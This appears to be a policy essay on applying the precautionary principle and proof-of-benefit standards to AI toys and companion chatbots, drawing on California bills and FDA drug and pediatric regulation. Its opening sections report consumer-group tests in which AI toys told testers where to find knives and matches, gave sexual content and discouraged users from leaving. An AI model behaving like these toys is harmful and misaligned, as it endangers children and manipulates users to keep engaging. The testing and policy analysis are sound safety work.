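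AI toys, such as teddy bears and robots that converse using a language model, are a good test of the precautionary standard because their users are very young and evidence is scarce. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four of them for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. Companies market such toys for ages 3 to 12, although many run on the same technology as adult chatbots. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models, yet three of the four toys relied on some version of ChatGPT, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators.

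The researchers asked the toys about dangerous objects and adult topics, and kept some conversations going because chatbots' safeguards tend to weaken over time. Kumma, a teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, did worst. It told them where to find knives, pills and matches, explained how to light a match, and discussed sexual practices at length, including some the researchers hadn't mentioned. Two of the four toys at times discouraged the researchers from leaving. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy's access for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025).

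Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026) rated the overall risk of three AI toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, as "Unacceptable". Carley (2026) reports in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* that more than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children.

PIRG tested seven toys for its next report, in November 2026. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), a stuffed panda from GoLabs gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. A plastic bunny from Alilo, marketed for children as young as 3, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, although the company had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first time. But Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

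These tests make the threat plausible. They don't show how often a child would hear such things, because the researchers were adults trying to make the toys fail. They also don't measure what the toys do to children over months of play, or whether children benefit from them. The repeat tests suggest that a company can fix at least some of the faults, but that its own assurance that it has fixed them is weak evidence.

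### When to choose the option with the best worst case

Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody knows them, but it can lead to absurdly cautious choices. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 depending on how things turn out, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

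The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), drawing on John Rawls, therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

1. Nobody can know the likelihoods of the outcomes, or estimates of them are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
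4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The likelihood of harm from AI toys is unknown for the risks that matter most. Testers could estimate how often a toy discusses knives by running enough conversations, but nobody can yet estimate how years of talking to an artificial friend affect a child. R.J. Cross of PIRG thinks the full effects won't be known until the first generation raised with such toys grows up.

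Children also seem to lose little by going without the toys. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) says that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", and a child without a talking bear can play with an ordinary one. It is less clear that children lose little by going without toys that teach, for example by helping them practice a second language.

Whether the outcomes are unacceptable is harder to settle. It would be terrible if a 4-year-old started a fire after learning from a toy bear how to strike a match. But Murray and colleagues estimate that there are at least 150,000 toy-related deaths and emergency-room injuries a year among US children aged 14 and under, and few people conclude that toys should be withdrawn. Lasting damage to the way many children form relationships is a better candidate for an unacceptable outcome, because it would be widespread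 and hard to undo.

That damage is also the least documented, so the requirement that outcomes be realistic is hardest to meet here. The evidence is indirect. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored California's toy bill, cites studies in which young children credited conversational AI with humanlike knowledge and authority. This seems enough to show that the threat is realistic, but not that it is likely. On balance, AI toys come close to meeting all four conditions, mainly because so little is lost by going without them.

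Pip fails the condition about gains, since a lonely teenager might lose a good deal without it, so the choice of rule matters. Suppose Pip is worth +15 if it turns out to help teenagers and −10 if it harms them, and withholding it is worth 0. Maximin supports withholding Pip, because the worst outcome of launching it is −10 and the worst outcome of withholding it is 0. Minimax regret instead minimizes the largest possible regret, which is the gap between an option's result and that of the best choice in hindsight. The regret is 10 for launching a harmful Pip and 15 for withholding a helpful one, so this rule supports launching. Some defenders of precaution prefer minimax regret because it counts forgone benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson replies that precaution means avoiding the worst case, so only maximin counts as precautionary.

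### Three objections

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including regulation, because every option carries some risk. It seems to give guidance, he argued, only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Launching Pip, for example, might lead to a teenager's suicide, but so might withholding it, if users who say such chatbots stopped their suicidal thoughts are right. A rule against any step that could plausibly lead to a death would forbid both.

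The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein's objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring precautions to be proportional, which means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also forbid it. Efficiency means that regulators should prefer the less costly of the consistent precautions. A ban on talking teddy bears seems consistent, since nobody has described a comparably serious harm from growing up without one. A ban on Pip may fail the consistency test. To justify it, a regulator would have to raise the standard of evidence, perhaps from a plausible harm to a well-supported one, and then show that the evidence against Pip meets the new standard while the evidence against withholding it does not. This largely meets Sunstein's objection, but it makes precaution depend on the comparison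 of risks that some of its supporters hoped to avoid.

John Harris and Søren Holm (2002) objected to versions of the principle that give evidence of harm more weight than evidence of safety or benefit. They argued that someone who keeps discounting one side's evidence will end up with distorted beliefs, which could do more harm than good in the long run. The usual reply is that only scientists need to weigh all evidence evenly, and regulators may act on evidence that wouldn't yet convince a scientist. That reply works if researchers look for both kinds of evidence. The toy tests looked for faults, as a safety test should, so a regulator who saw only those results would have one-sided evidence, even after weighing it fairly.

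A third objection is that nobody can prove a product harmless, so a duty to prove safety amounts to a permanent ban. This is true if "safe" means that no harm will ever occur. Toy law avoids the problem by setting limits. US rules allow up to 100 parts per million of lead in a children's toy, and a laboratory can check whether a toy meets that limit without proving that no child will ever be hurt. A regulator could require that an AI toy produce no more than one dangerous reply in 1,000 long test conversations.

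Slow effects on children are harder to handle this way because no comparable test exists. To rule out with the conventional 95% confidence a serious harm that affects more than one child in 10,000, a regulator would need about 30,000 children to use the toy without a single case. The developer would have to follow them long enough for the harm to appear. A regulator that wants this kind of evidence has to choose a tolerable rate and accept that a small company may not be able to afford the study.

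### SB 867: a ban that no evidence can lift

California enacted SB 867 on September 10, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans the manufacture and sale of any toy that includes a companion chatbot. A toy is a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16, which legislators lowered from 18. The ban expires on January 1, 2031. It doesn't seem to cover toys that talk but can't sustain a relationship over multiple interactions.

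The law relies on private lawsuits. Someone injured by a violation can seek a court order and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Unlike in a product liability case, the claimant doesn't have to show that the toy was defective, because selling it was already illegal.

Children Now called the bill a "precautionary approach" that would give policymakers and experts time to develop safety standards. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, also described it as a pause to let lawmakers modernize the rules, and reported that it passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly 74 to 1.

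In *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), the free-market Reason Foundation had objected to the earlier, under-18 version. It argued that the bill would ban a toy with content filters and parental controls on the same terms as one with no safeguards, so manufacturers would have no reason to compete on safety. It also predicted that lawmakers would be no closer to a workable framework when the ban expired.

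The complaint about safeguards also holds for the final text. A company could complete a flawless three-year study, which might satisfy a precautionary standard, and still be unable to sell its bear in California before 2031. The law therefore assigns developers no burden of proof, because no evidence would let them sell sooner. Manufacturers still have some incentive to improve, since they can sell elsewhere and may hope to influence what California does next, but the law adds little to that incentive.

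The prediction about 2031 is also plausible, because SB 867 doesn't require anyone to gather evidence. It doesn't fund a study, direct an agency to write a safety test or make companies report what happens where their toys remain on sale. Waiting is more useful if someone gathers evidence in the meantime. If nobody does, legislators in 2030 will have to decide whether to extend the ban with much the same evidence they had in 2026. If they do nothing, the toys will become legal again, and the burden of proof will fall on anyone who thinks they are dangerous.

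Evidence may still come from other states and countries, where children will go on using AI toys and researchers can study them. The ban also covers possession only with intent to sell or exchange, so a Californian university could probably study toys it had bought out of state. But a Californian company apparently couldn't build a safer prototype even for a trial, because the ban on manufacture has no exception for research. Legislators could have kept the ban and added a research exception, a duty to develop a test, and a way for toys that passed it to go on sale. If the test was reliable, this would have been the better precaution by Steel's efficiency requirement, because it would have protected children with fewer downsides.

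Some campaigners now want retailers to adopt something closer to a true precautionary standard. On November 23, 2026, more than 150 child safety groups and experts urged Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent testing shows they are safe. "The precautionary principle applies," they wrote in a letter quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026). Mortimer's *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (2026) reports that in Britain, 52 members of the House of Commons and House of Lords want the toys off sale until they are proven safe.

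*Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon removed toys from at least eight brands and told PIRG that sellers of AI toys must be pre-approved and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. The advocacy group Fairplay announced on December 4 that eBay was also removing AI toys for children. Amazon's policy at least gives manufacturers a way back onto the market. However, Fairplay says it is unclear how pre-approval will work, and a private company can change its requirements at any time.

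### AB 1064: "not foreseeably capable"

A year before SB 867, the California legislature passed a bill that did set a condition for offering chatbots to children. *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (AGORA, 2025) would have barred operators from making a companion chatbot available to anyone under 18 "unless the companion chatbot is not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behavior. These included encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, offering unsupervised therapy, engaging in sexually explicit interactions, and putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of accuracy or the child's safety.

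Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. In his veto message, reproduced in *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (Tosney, 2025), he supported the bill's goal but warned that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that adolescents have to learn to use AI safely, which they can't do if the law keeps it from them. He had just signed SB 243, which requires crisis protocols and reminders to take breaks, and he promised to work on another bill the next year.

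Industry opponents had made a similar argument in more detail. They said the definition of a companion chatbot would cover general-purpose models, and that a chatbot giving ordinary weight-loss tips could encourage disordered eating in a child with an undisclosed illness. They also asked how a chatbot should answer a 7-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. Supporters replied that the bill dealt only with the most harmful behavior, and that companies had chosen the designs that led to it.

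The opponents' best point is about the word "capable". Suppose a chatbot has two million conversations with children a day and encourages self-harm in one of every million. The developer can foresee that this will happen about twice a day, so the chatbot is foreseeably capable of it. Read literally, the phrase therefore requires proof of zero harm, which makes precaution impossible to satisfy, although a court might have read it to cover only failures that reasonable safeguards would have prevented. A maximum failure rate, measured in a specified test, would have been strict but achievable.

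It is less clear whether AB 1064 would have moved the burden of proof, because no clause assigned it. Under California's Evidence Code, a party generally has to prove the facts essential to its own claim or defense. The operator would therefore have had to prove that its chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of the listed behavior if that was an exception for it to invoke, but the state would have had to prove foreseeable capability if that was part of the violation. Tosney's summary supports the second reading, since it describes a ban on chatbots that are foreseeably capable of the listed behavior. The bill also had no approval stage, so an operator could have launched a chatbot on its own judgment and had to defend that decision only if someone sued.

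AB 1064 is more naturally read as setting a stricter rule and leaving the state to prove that an operator had broken it. Proving a violation would have been much easier than proving harm in a case like *Raine*. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation without showing that any child was hurt, and a few transcripts of a chatbot encouraging a tester to starve might have been enough to show capability. Families suing for damages would still have had to prove actual harm resulting from the violation, so the bill did little to ease the hardest part of their case.

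Earlier drafts of AB 1064 came closer to shifting the burden. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *AB 1064* (2025), they would have created a standards board to write criteria for weighing the likely harms of children's AI products against their expected benefits. Developers would have had to submit risk assessments to the board, which is a burden of production. Legislators dropped the board before the final vote, and supporters said the bill was narrowed because of California's budget problems. In 2026 legislators tried again with SB 1119, which attaches conditions to chatbots that children use.

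## Requiring proof of benefit: how drug approval works

Drug approval is the best-developed example of a proof-of-benefit standard. US law has required proof of benefit for new medicines since 1962. By contrast, a company could not have satisfied SB 867 or the final version of AB 1064 by proving that its chatbot benefits children.

### From notification to approval

Before 1938, a US company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937 an untested liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the outrage helped pass the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. According to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, companies then had to submit evidence of safety, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, so the default still favored sale.

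The 1938 law did not require evidence that a drug worked. Officials sometimes demanded it anyway for drugs to treat deadly conditions that already had an effective treatment, because a worthless drug is dangerous if patients take it instead of a good one. The same reasoning applies to the imaginary chatbot Pip. Even if Pip is harmless in itself, it could hurt a depressed 15-year-old who uses it in place of a therapist.

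In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because the clinical evidence was thin, especially on long-term toxicity. A year later, foreign health officials linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the drug caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide.

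Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market, but the company had already given it to about 20,000 Americans as an "experimental" drug. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 article by Seidman, reports that 624 of them were pregnant and that doctors had no legal duty to tell patients the drug was experimental. The FDA eventually identified 17 US cases of birth defects linked to thalidomide.

The thalidomide case is a weaker argument for requiring proof of benefit than its fame suggests. The drug did work as a sedative, and Kelsey stopped it under a law that covered only safety. The episode mainly exposed unsupervised testing and a rule that allowed a drug onto the market if officials ran out of time. The demand for proof of effectiveness came separately, from hearings on the drug industry that Senator Estes Kefauver began in 1959. The amendments Congress passed in October 1962 addressed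 all of these problems by requiring companies to show that a drug worked, researchers to get consent from most trial subjects, and the FDA to approve a drug before it could go on sale.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Today the company produces and pays for most of the evidence, and the FDA judges it:

| Step | What the company has to show or do | Who can stop it | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
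| Laboratory and animal tests | Show that the drug is reasonably safe to try in people | FDA, which has 30 days to object to the first human trial | Company |
| Phase 1 trial, about 20 to 100 people | Find what dose people tolerate | FDA or an ethics committee | Company |
| Phase 2 trial, up to several hundred patients | Find early signs of benefit and common side effects | FDA or an ethics committee | Company |
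| Phase 3 trial, about 300 to 3,000 patients | Show benefit against a placebo or an existing treatment | FDA or an ethics committee | Company |
| Review and labeling | Show that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use | FDA | Company, through a fee of more than $4 million, and taxpayers |
| Post-market monitoring | Report adverse reactions and run any further studies the FDA orders | FDA | Company and taxpayers |

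A first human trial may begin 30 days after the application is filed unless the FDA objects. The 1938 law treated sale similarly, with a 60-day wait, but today the FDA must approve a drug before it can be sold. The stricter rule for sale makes sense because an early trial exposes a few dozen consenting people under supervision, while sale may expose millions.

The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, dose and group of patients, and the label states all three. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would have been on the market if it cured leukemia. The agency did approve it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with strict controls to prevent pregnancy. Doctors may prescribe a drug for uses not on the label, but companies may not promote it for those uses. Separate rules govern testing in children.

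Monitoring continues after approval because a trial that gives a drug to 3,000 people will usually miss a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. Companies must report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days. But if the FDA wants to withdraw a drug, it has to state its grounds and offer the company a hearing, which moves much of the practical burden back to the regulator.

### What counts as substantial evidence

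The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which it defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations" by qualified experts. A well-controlled trial compares people who get the drug with similar people who don't, usually by assigning people to the two groups at random, so that nobody credits the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. Testimonials don't meet this standard, and neither would Replika users' reports that the chatbot had halted their suicidal thoughts.

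For decades the FDA usually expected two such trials. If a drug doesn't work, a single trial at the usual threshold has a one in 40 chance of suggesting that it does. The chance of two independent trials both doing so is one in 1,600. A second trial also guards against problems that these odds don't account for, such as an unusual group of patients or a badly run clinic.

Congress amended the law in 1997 to let the FDA accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence". According to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*, the agency's commissioner, Martin Makary, and a senior official, Vinay Prasad, announced on February 18, 2026 that this would be the default for new drugs. According to Citeline's *Real-World Data Or Studies Of Competitor Drugs Can Serve As Confirmatory Evidence*, the types of confirmatory evidence in an earlier FDA draft included data from ordinary medical care and studies of similar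 drugs.

The change is smaller than it sounds, because many recent drugs had already reached the market on one main trial, according to BioPharma Dive. It is also less settled than a new law would be, because the agency's leaders could return to two trials without asking Congress. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, which explains how companies can rely on one trial, was still a draft in mid-2026. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported a new acting head on December 1.

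Public Citizen, a consumer group, objects that Makary and Prasad cited no evidence for their prediction that the policy would produce a surge in drug development. Patients will lose more protection if the FDA accepts weaker confirmatory evidence, because a useless drug's chance of approval would then rise from one in 1,600 towards one in 40.

### Testing drugs that were already on sale

In 1962, about 4,000 drugs on the market had been cleared by the FDA only for safety. The new law required the agency to find out whether they worked, and this review became the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI). Lawmakers who wanted proof of benefit from companion chatbots would face a similar problem, because millions of people already use them.

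The FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 panels of six experts. Between 1966 and 1969, the panels assessed company data on about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. They found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed, and rated 40% of the uses less than effective. The FDA then had to act on the ratings, and companies often challenged it in court. It had finished 98% of the work by 1984, and concluded that about one-third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective.

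DESI is strong evidence that popularity doesn't prove benefit, because doctors had prescribed many of these drugs for years without discovering that they were useless. The manufacturer Upjohn defended its antibiotic Panalba partly by pointing to its wide use, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1970 that commercial success alone was not substantial evidence. A chatbot company that cited its millions of satisfied users as evidence of benefit would be making the same argument.

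The review also shows why a legislature might hesitate to remove every unproven product at once. About two-thirds of the drugs turned out to work, and patients would have lost them during the review. But the FDA's gentler approach left some useless drugs on sale for two decades. A better rule for chatbots might set each company a deadline for submitting a trial, and suspend sales to minors if the company missed it. The process would have to be much faster than DESI, because companies would replace their models before even a three-year review was finished.

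### The dispute over lost drugs

Proof of benefit is expensive. Seidman notes that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted a 27-page report for a new product in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for an anesthetic in 1968. Higher costs deter companies from developing some drugs, and longer testing delays the rest.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16, according to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021). By Peltzman's estimates, as reported by Seidman, consumers saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million because fewer drugs and less information reached them, and another $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

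Peltzman estimated how much money people had wasted on ineffective drugs before 1962. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, demand for a new drug would have fallen as doctors learned the truth. Since demand was about the same four years after a drug's launch, he concluded there had been little waste.

DESI suggests a different explanation, that doctors often failed to learn whether a drug worked. Seidman observes that a doctor can't learn much from experience without large controlled experiments, because patients recover or decline for many reasons. Peltzman did find that drugs the American Medical Association rated ineffective lost market share, so doctors learned something. But steady sales are weak evidence that a product works, and they would be weaker still for a companion chatbot, whose most loyal users may be those dependent on it.

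Critics also doubted that the law had caused the whole decline in new drugs. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, acknowledges that the decline began some months before the amendments took effect and occurred in other countries too. Companies may have become more cautious after thalidomide whatever the law required. The FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had held steady, though Peltzman replied that its definition of "important" was subjective. But Gieringer also cites a later study by Steven Wiggins that used only data from the 1970s and still found that regulation had reduced new drug introductions by 60%.

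At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britons could get and Americans could not. The challenge was unfair because Peltzman's argument was partly about drugs that nobody had developed.

The pharmacologist William Wardell answered the challenge by comparing the drugs available in Britain and the United States, and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from stricter rules. One of the drugs Peltzman's side cited, practolol, was a British heart drug that suited some patients with asthma better than the American alternative. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it could seriously damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Even so, Wardell had a point about delay. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, reportedly because of one very suspicious official.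 In 1974 the agency retracted its claim that Americans were missing nothing.

The lost benefits were probably real, although Peltzman's estimate of their size is hard to trust. Some of the loss came from slow review, which a government can fix without lowering the standard of proof. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund FDA reviewers, and the FDA has committed to performance goals in return. Mulligan cites research by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, who found that the 1992 reforms greatly benefited consumers with minimal loss of safety. A chatbot regulator would need enough staff from the start, or people would mistake its delays for a fault in the standard of proof.

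### How severity changes the acceptable error rate

The usual limit of 2.5% on the chance of approving a useless drug is the same for mild and fatal diseases. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate the limit that would minimize expected harm to patients. It would be 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual figure, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is much less deadly.

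Their method weighs two mistakes. A false approval exposes patients to the side effects of a drug that doesn't help them, and a false refusal leaves them with the disease. An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, scores both harms on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). It sets the harm from side effects at 0.07 for every drug and estimates the severity of each disease from US data on deaths and disability. Before the trial, it gives the drug a 50% chance of working. The calculation then finds the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected harm, counting harm to patients in the trial and to those waiting for its result. The 2015 figures include:

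| Disease | Severity (0 to 1) | Best limit on false approvals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs work. If half do, and the trial almost always detects a working drug, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs approved under the 27.9% limit would be useless. If only one candidate in ten worked, the share would be about 72%, and the best limit would be stricter. The model also assumes that the limit doesn't affect which drugs are submitted, although an easier test would probably attract weaker candidates.

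The principle holds despite these objections, because a patient with no other treatment loses more when regulators wrongly refuse a drug. But the FDA has not based its trial rules on it. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the first method in a new FDA draft still ties trial design to a fixed rate of false approvals.

Suicidal teenagers do not need less protection from an unproven chatbot because their condition is grave. Someone with advanced pancreatic cancer has little remaining life to lose if a drug fails, but a suicidal 15-year-old will probably recover and live for decades, and may be unusually easy for a bad chatbot to harm. Severity here makes it more harmful both to approve a bad chatbot and to withhold a good one, so any formula has to include the two harms separately.

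### Lower burdens for the gravely ill

US drug law makes some exceptions for serious illness. Under accelerated approval, introduced in 1992, a company can sell a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumor shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, a confirmatory trial follows. The company still has to prove benefit, but it can do so while patients are using the drug.

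Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish the confirmatory trial quickly. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals up to that time had incomplete confirmatory trials, and about a third of those were behind schedule. Meanwhile, patients may be paying for a drug that does nothing. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. A confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, found that it neither prevented premature births nor made newborns healthier. The company contested the FDA's proposal to withdraw it, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

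Congress responded in December 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and by speeding up the process for withdrawing that approval. A regulator that let Pip launch on early results, such as lower loneliness scores after two weeks, would need both powers. It would also need evidence that those scores predict how teenagers are doing a year later.

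Expanded access, a narrower exception, lets a patient with a serious or life-threatening disease use an unapproved drug outside a trial if there is no comparable alternative and the likely benefit justifies the risk. The patient's doctor has to apply, and the company has to agree to supply the drug. The FDA permits nearly all requests. The company can't market the drug and can generally recover only its direct costs, so it still has a strong reason to finish its trials. For Pip, the equivalent would be supervised use by a few severely isolated teenagers whose therapists had no other options.

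### What carries over to AI

Much of the drug model would work for Pip. The company could recruit 2,000 lonely teenagers, give half of them Pip and put the others on a six-month waiting list. It would have to define success in advance, for example as less loneliness with no increase in self-harm and no loss of time with friends. An independent agency could judge the result, limit what the company may claim and require reports of harm after launch. Few people know how to test a companion chatbot this way, but that isn't a strong objection. Robert Temple of the FDA recalls that most people didn't know how to run controlled trials of drugs either when the law first required them in 1962.

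Unlike a drug, though, a chatbot has no fixed formula. A tablet that the FDA approved in 2010 contains the same active ingredient today, while Pip's developer might replace the underlying language model before a six-month trial had ended. A regulator could approve one version and require new evidence after major changes, but it would have to decide which changes are major. Drug regulators are starting to face this problem too. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes draft guidance on therapies tailored to individual patients. That approach relies on knowing the biological cause of a disease, and nobody understands the causes of loneliness nearly as well.

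Chatbots also have no defined dose. Suppose 90% of Pip's users spend 20 minutes a day with it and gain one point on a well-being scale, while the other 10% spend five hours a day and lose six points. Users gain 0.3 points on average, so Pip could pass a large trial while seriously harming one user in ten. The company could limit daily use, which would give Pip something like a maximum dose, or the regulator could require separate results for heavy users. Separate results would be harder to interpret, because teenagers who were already getting worse might use Pip more.

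The lack of a single indication, or approved use, is less of a problem for Pip than for a general-purpose chatbot. Pip's maker sells it as a companion, so a trial can test whether it is a good one. People use general-purpose chatbots to do homework, find recipes and talk about suicidal thoughts, often in the same week. DESI's panels judged thousands of drugs use by use, but a doctor decided what each patient took them for. A teenager can start using a homework chatbot as a therapist without anyone else knowing. Regulators could require proof of benefit for the uses a company promotes and treat common unpromoted uses as a safety problem.

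Patents and periods of legal exclusivity also keep competitors from copying a new drug for years, which helps its maker pay for the trials. Chatbot companies cannot expect the same protection, so if Pip's developer proved that a certain style of conversation relieves loneliness, rivals could imitate it within weeks. A legislature that required drug-style trials might therefore have to bar rivals from relying on the first company's results for a few years, or charge all chatbot companies a fee to fund trials of features they share.

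## Evidence for children: pediatric drug and device rules

The FDA approves a drug for the kinds of patients its maker has studied, and for most of the twentieth century those patients were adults. Many people thought it wrong to experiment on children, and companies had little to gain from it. But doctors could prescribe adult drugs to children, and often had to guess the dose. In the 1950s some premature babies died after doctors gave them the antibiotic chloramphenicol, which a newborn's liver clears much more slowly than an adult's does. Before 1997, more than 80% of approved drugs had no labeling specific to children, according to FDA's *Historic milestone* (2022).

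So children who were kept out of trials still received untested drugs, but in ordinary practice, where, unlike in a trial, usually nobody recorded the results. A rule that kept teenagers out of studies of Pip, the hypothetical companion chatbot, could have the same effect if they went on using similar chatbots at home.

### Requiring drug studies and rewarding them

Congress first tried rewarding companies for studying their drugs in children. Under a 1997 law, which the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act renewed in 2002, the FDA can send a company a written request for these studies. A company that carries them out gets another six months of protection from generic competitors, even if the drug turns out not to work in children. This makes sense because doctors need to know that too.

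The FDA also issued a rule in 1998 that required pediatric studies, but a federal court struck it down in 2002 because Congress had not given the agency that power. Congress passed the Pediatric Research Equity Act in 2003, which requires a company that wants approval for a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or way of taking a drug to assess the drug's safety, effectiveness and dosing in children. The FDA can waive this duty, or defer it so that adults don't have to wait for the pediatric studies.

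By September 2022, the FDA was reporting new pediatric information on the labels of more than 1,000 drugs and biologics. The number of products may be smaller, because the FDA also described these as 1,000 labeling changes, and its *Pediatric Labeling Changes* explains that one product can have several. A change can be an approval for children, a dose, or a warning against use. The National Academies' *Safe and Effective Medicines for Children* (2012) counted 425 changes between July 1998 and October 2011, so the pace seems to have picked up since then.

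Companies rarely refuse to do studies in return for the reward. The FDA's report to Congress, *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*, shows that they accepted 92 of the 96 study requests the agency issued between July 2015 and June 2020. Companies usually propose the studies themselves, which makes this acceptance rate less impressive. From July 2017 to June 2020, the FDA received 170 proposals and issued 48 requests, so it seems mostly to ask for studies that companies are already willing to do.

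The reward also depends on how much adults spend on a drug. Six more months without competition could bring in up to $1 billion for a drug with sales of $2 billion a year, but only $2 million for one with sales of $4 million, however badly children need it. Companies get no reward for studying a drug whose patents have expired. The National Institutes of Health therefore pays for studies of these drugs, and by mid-2020 its program had led to new labeling for ten of them, seven in the previous five years. That is a small number for 18 years of work, but probably no company would have paid for those studies.

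For rare childhood diseases, Congress added a different reward in 2012. A company that wins approval for a qualifying drug receives a voucher for a faster FDA review of another product, and it can sell the voucher. Vouchers often sell for $100–200 million, according to Polsinelli's *New FDA Drug Reforms* (2026). The FDA had awarded 63 vouchers for 47 diseases by the time Congress renewed the program in February 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill*.

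The requirement also has weaknesses. On average, pediatric information reaches a drug's label about six years after the drug's first approval, so a child who is 8 when a drug is approved for adults may be 14 before doctors have a tested dose. Companies can request extensions, and the FDA granted about 70% of the requests it decided between January 2015 and June 2020. The requirement also mostly exempts orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. FDAnews' *FDA Tells Congress Many Orphan Drugs Lack Pediatric Labeling* (2019) reported that 127 of 348 approved orphan uses relevant to children lacked full pediatric labeling. The FDA has suggested that Congress end the exemption.

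Until recently, a company that ignored the requirement risked little more than a public letter. The *Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act*, which the U.S. House passed, proposed to remove a clause that shielded such companies from penalties. Congress included a version of the bill in a spending law enacted on February 3, 2026, more than 22 years after it created the requirement. According to Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck's *A Closer Look at FDA Policies Included in the Consolidated Appropriations Act*, the FDA must still send a letter and allow 45 days for a reply. If the agency then finds that the company has not pursued the studies with due diligence, it can treat the drug as misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

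### What device makers have to show

Medical devices have the same problem. *FDA Approval of Cardiac Valve Devices Implanted in a National Cohort* (Wunnava, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FDA has approved few heart valves for children, so surgeons routinely implant adult valves instead.

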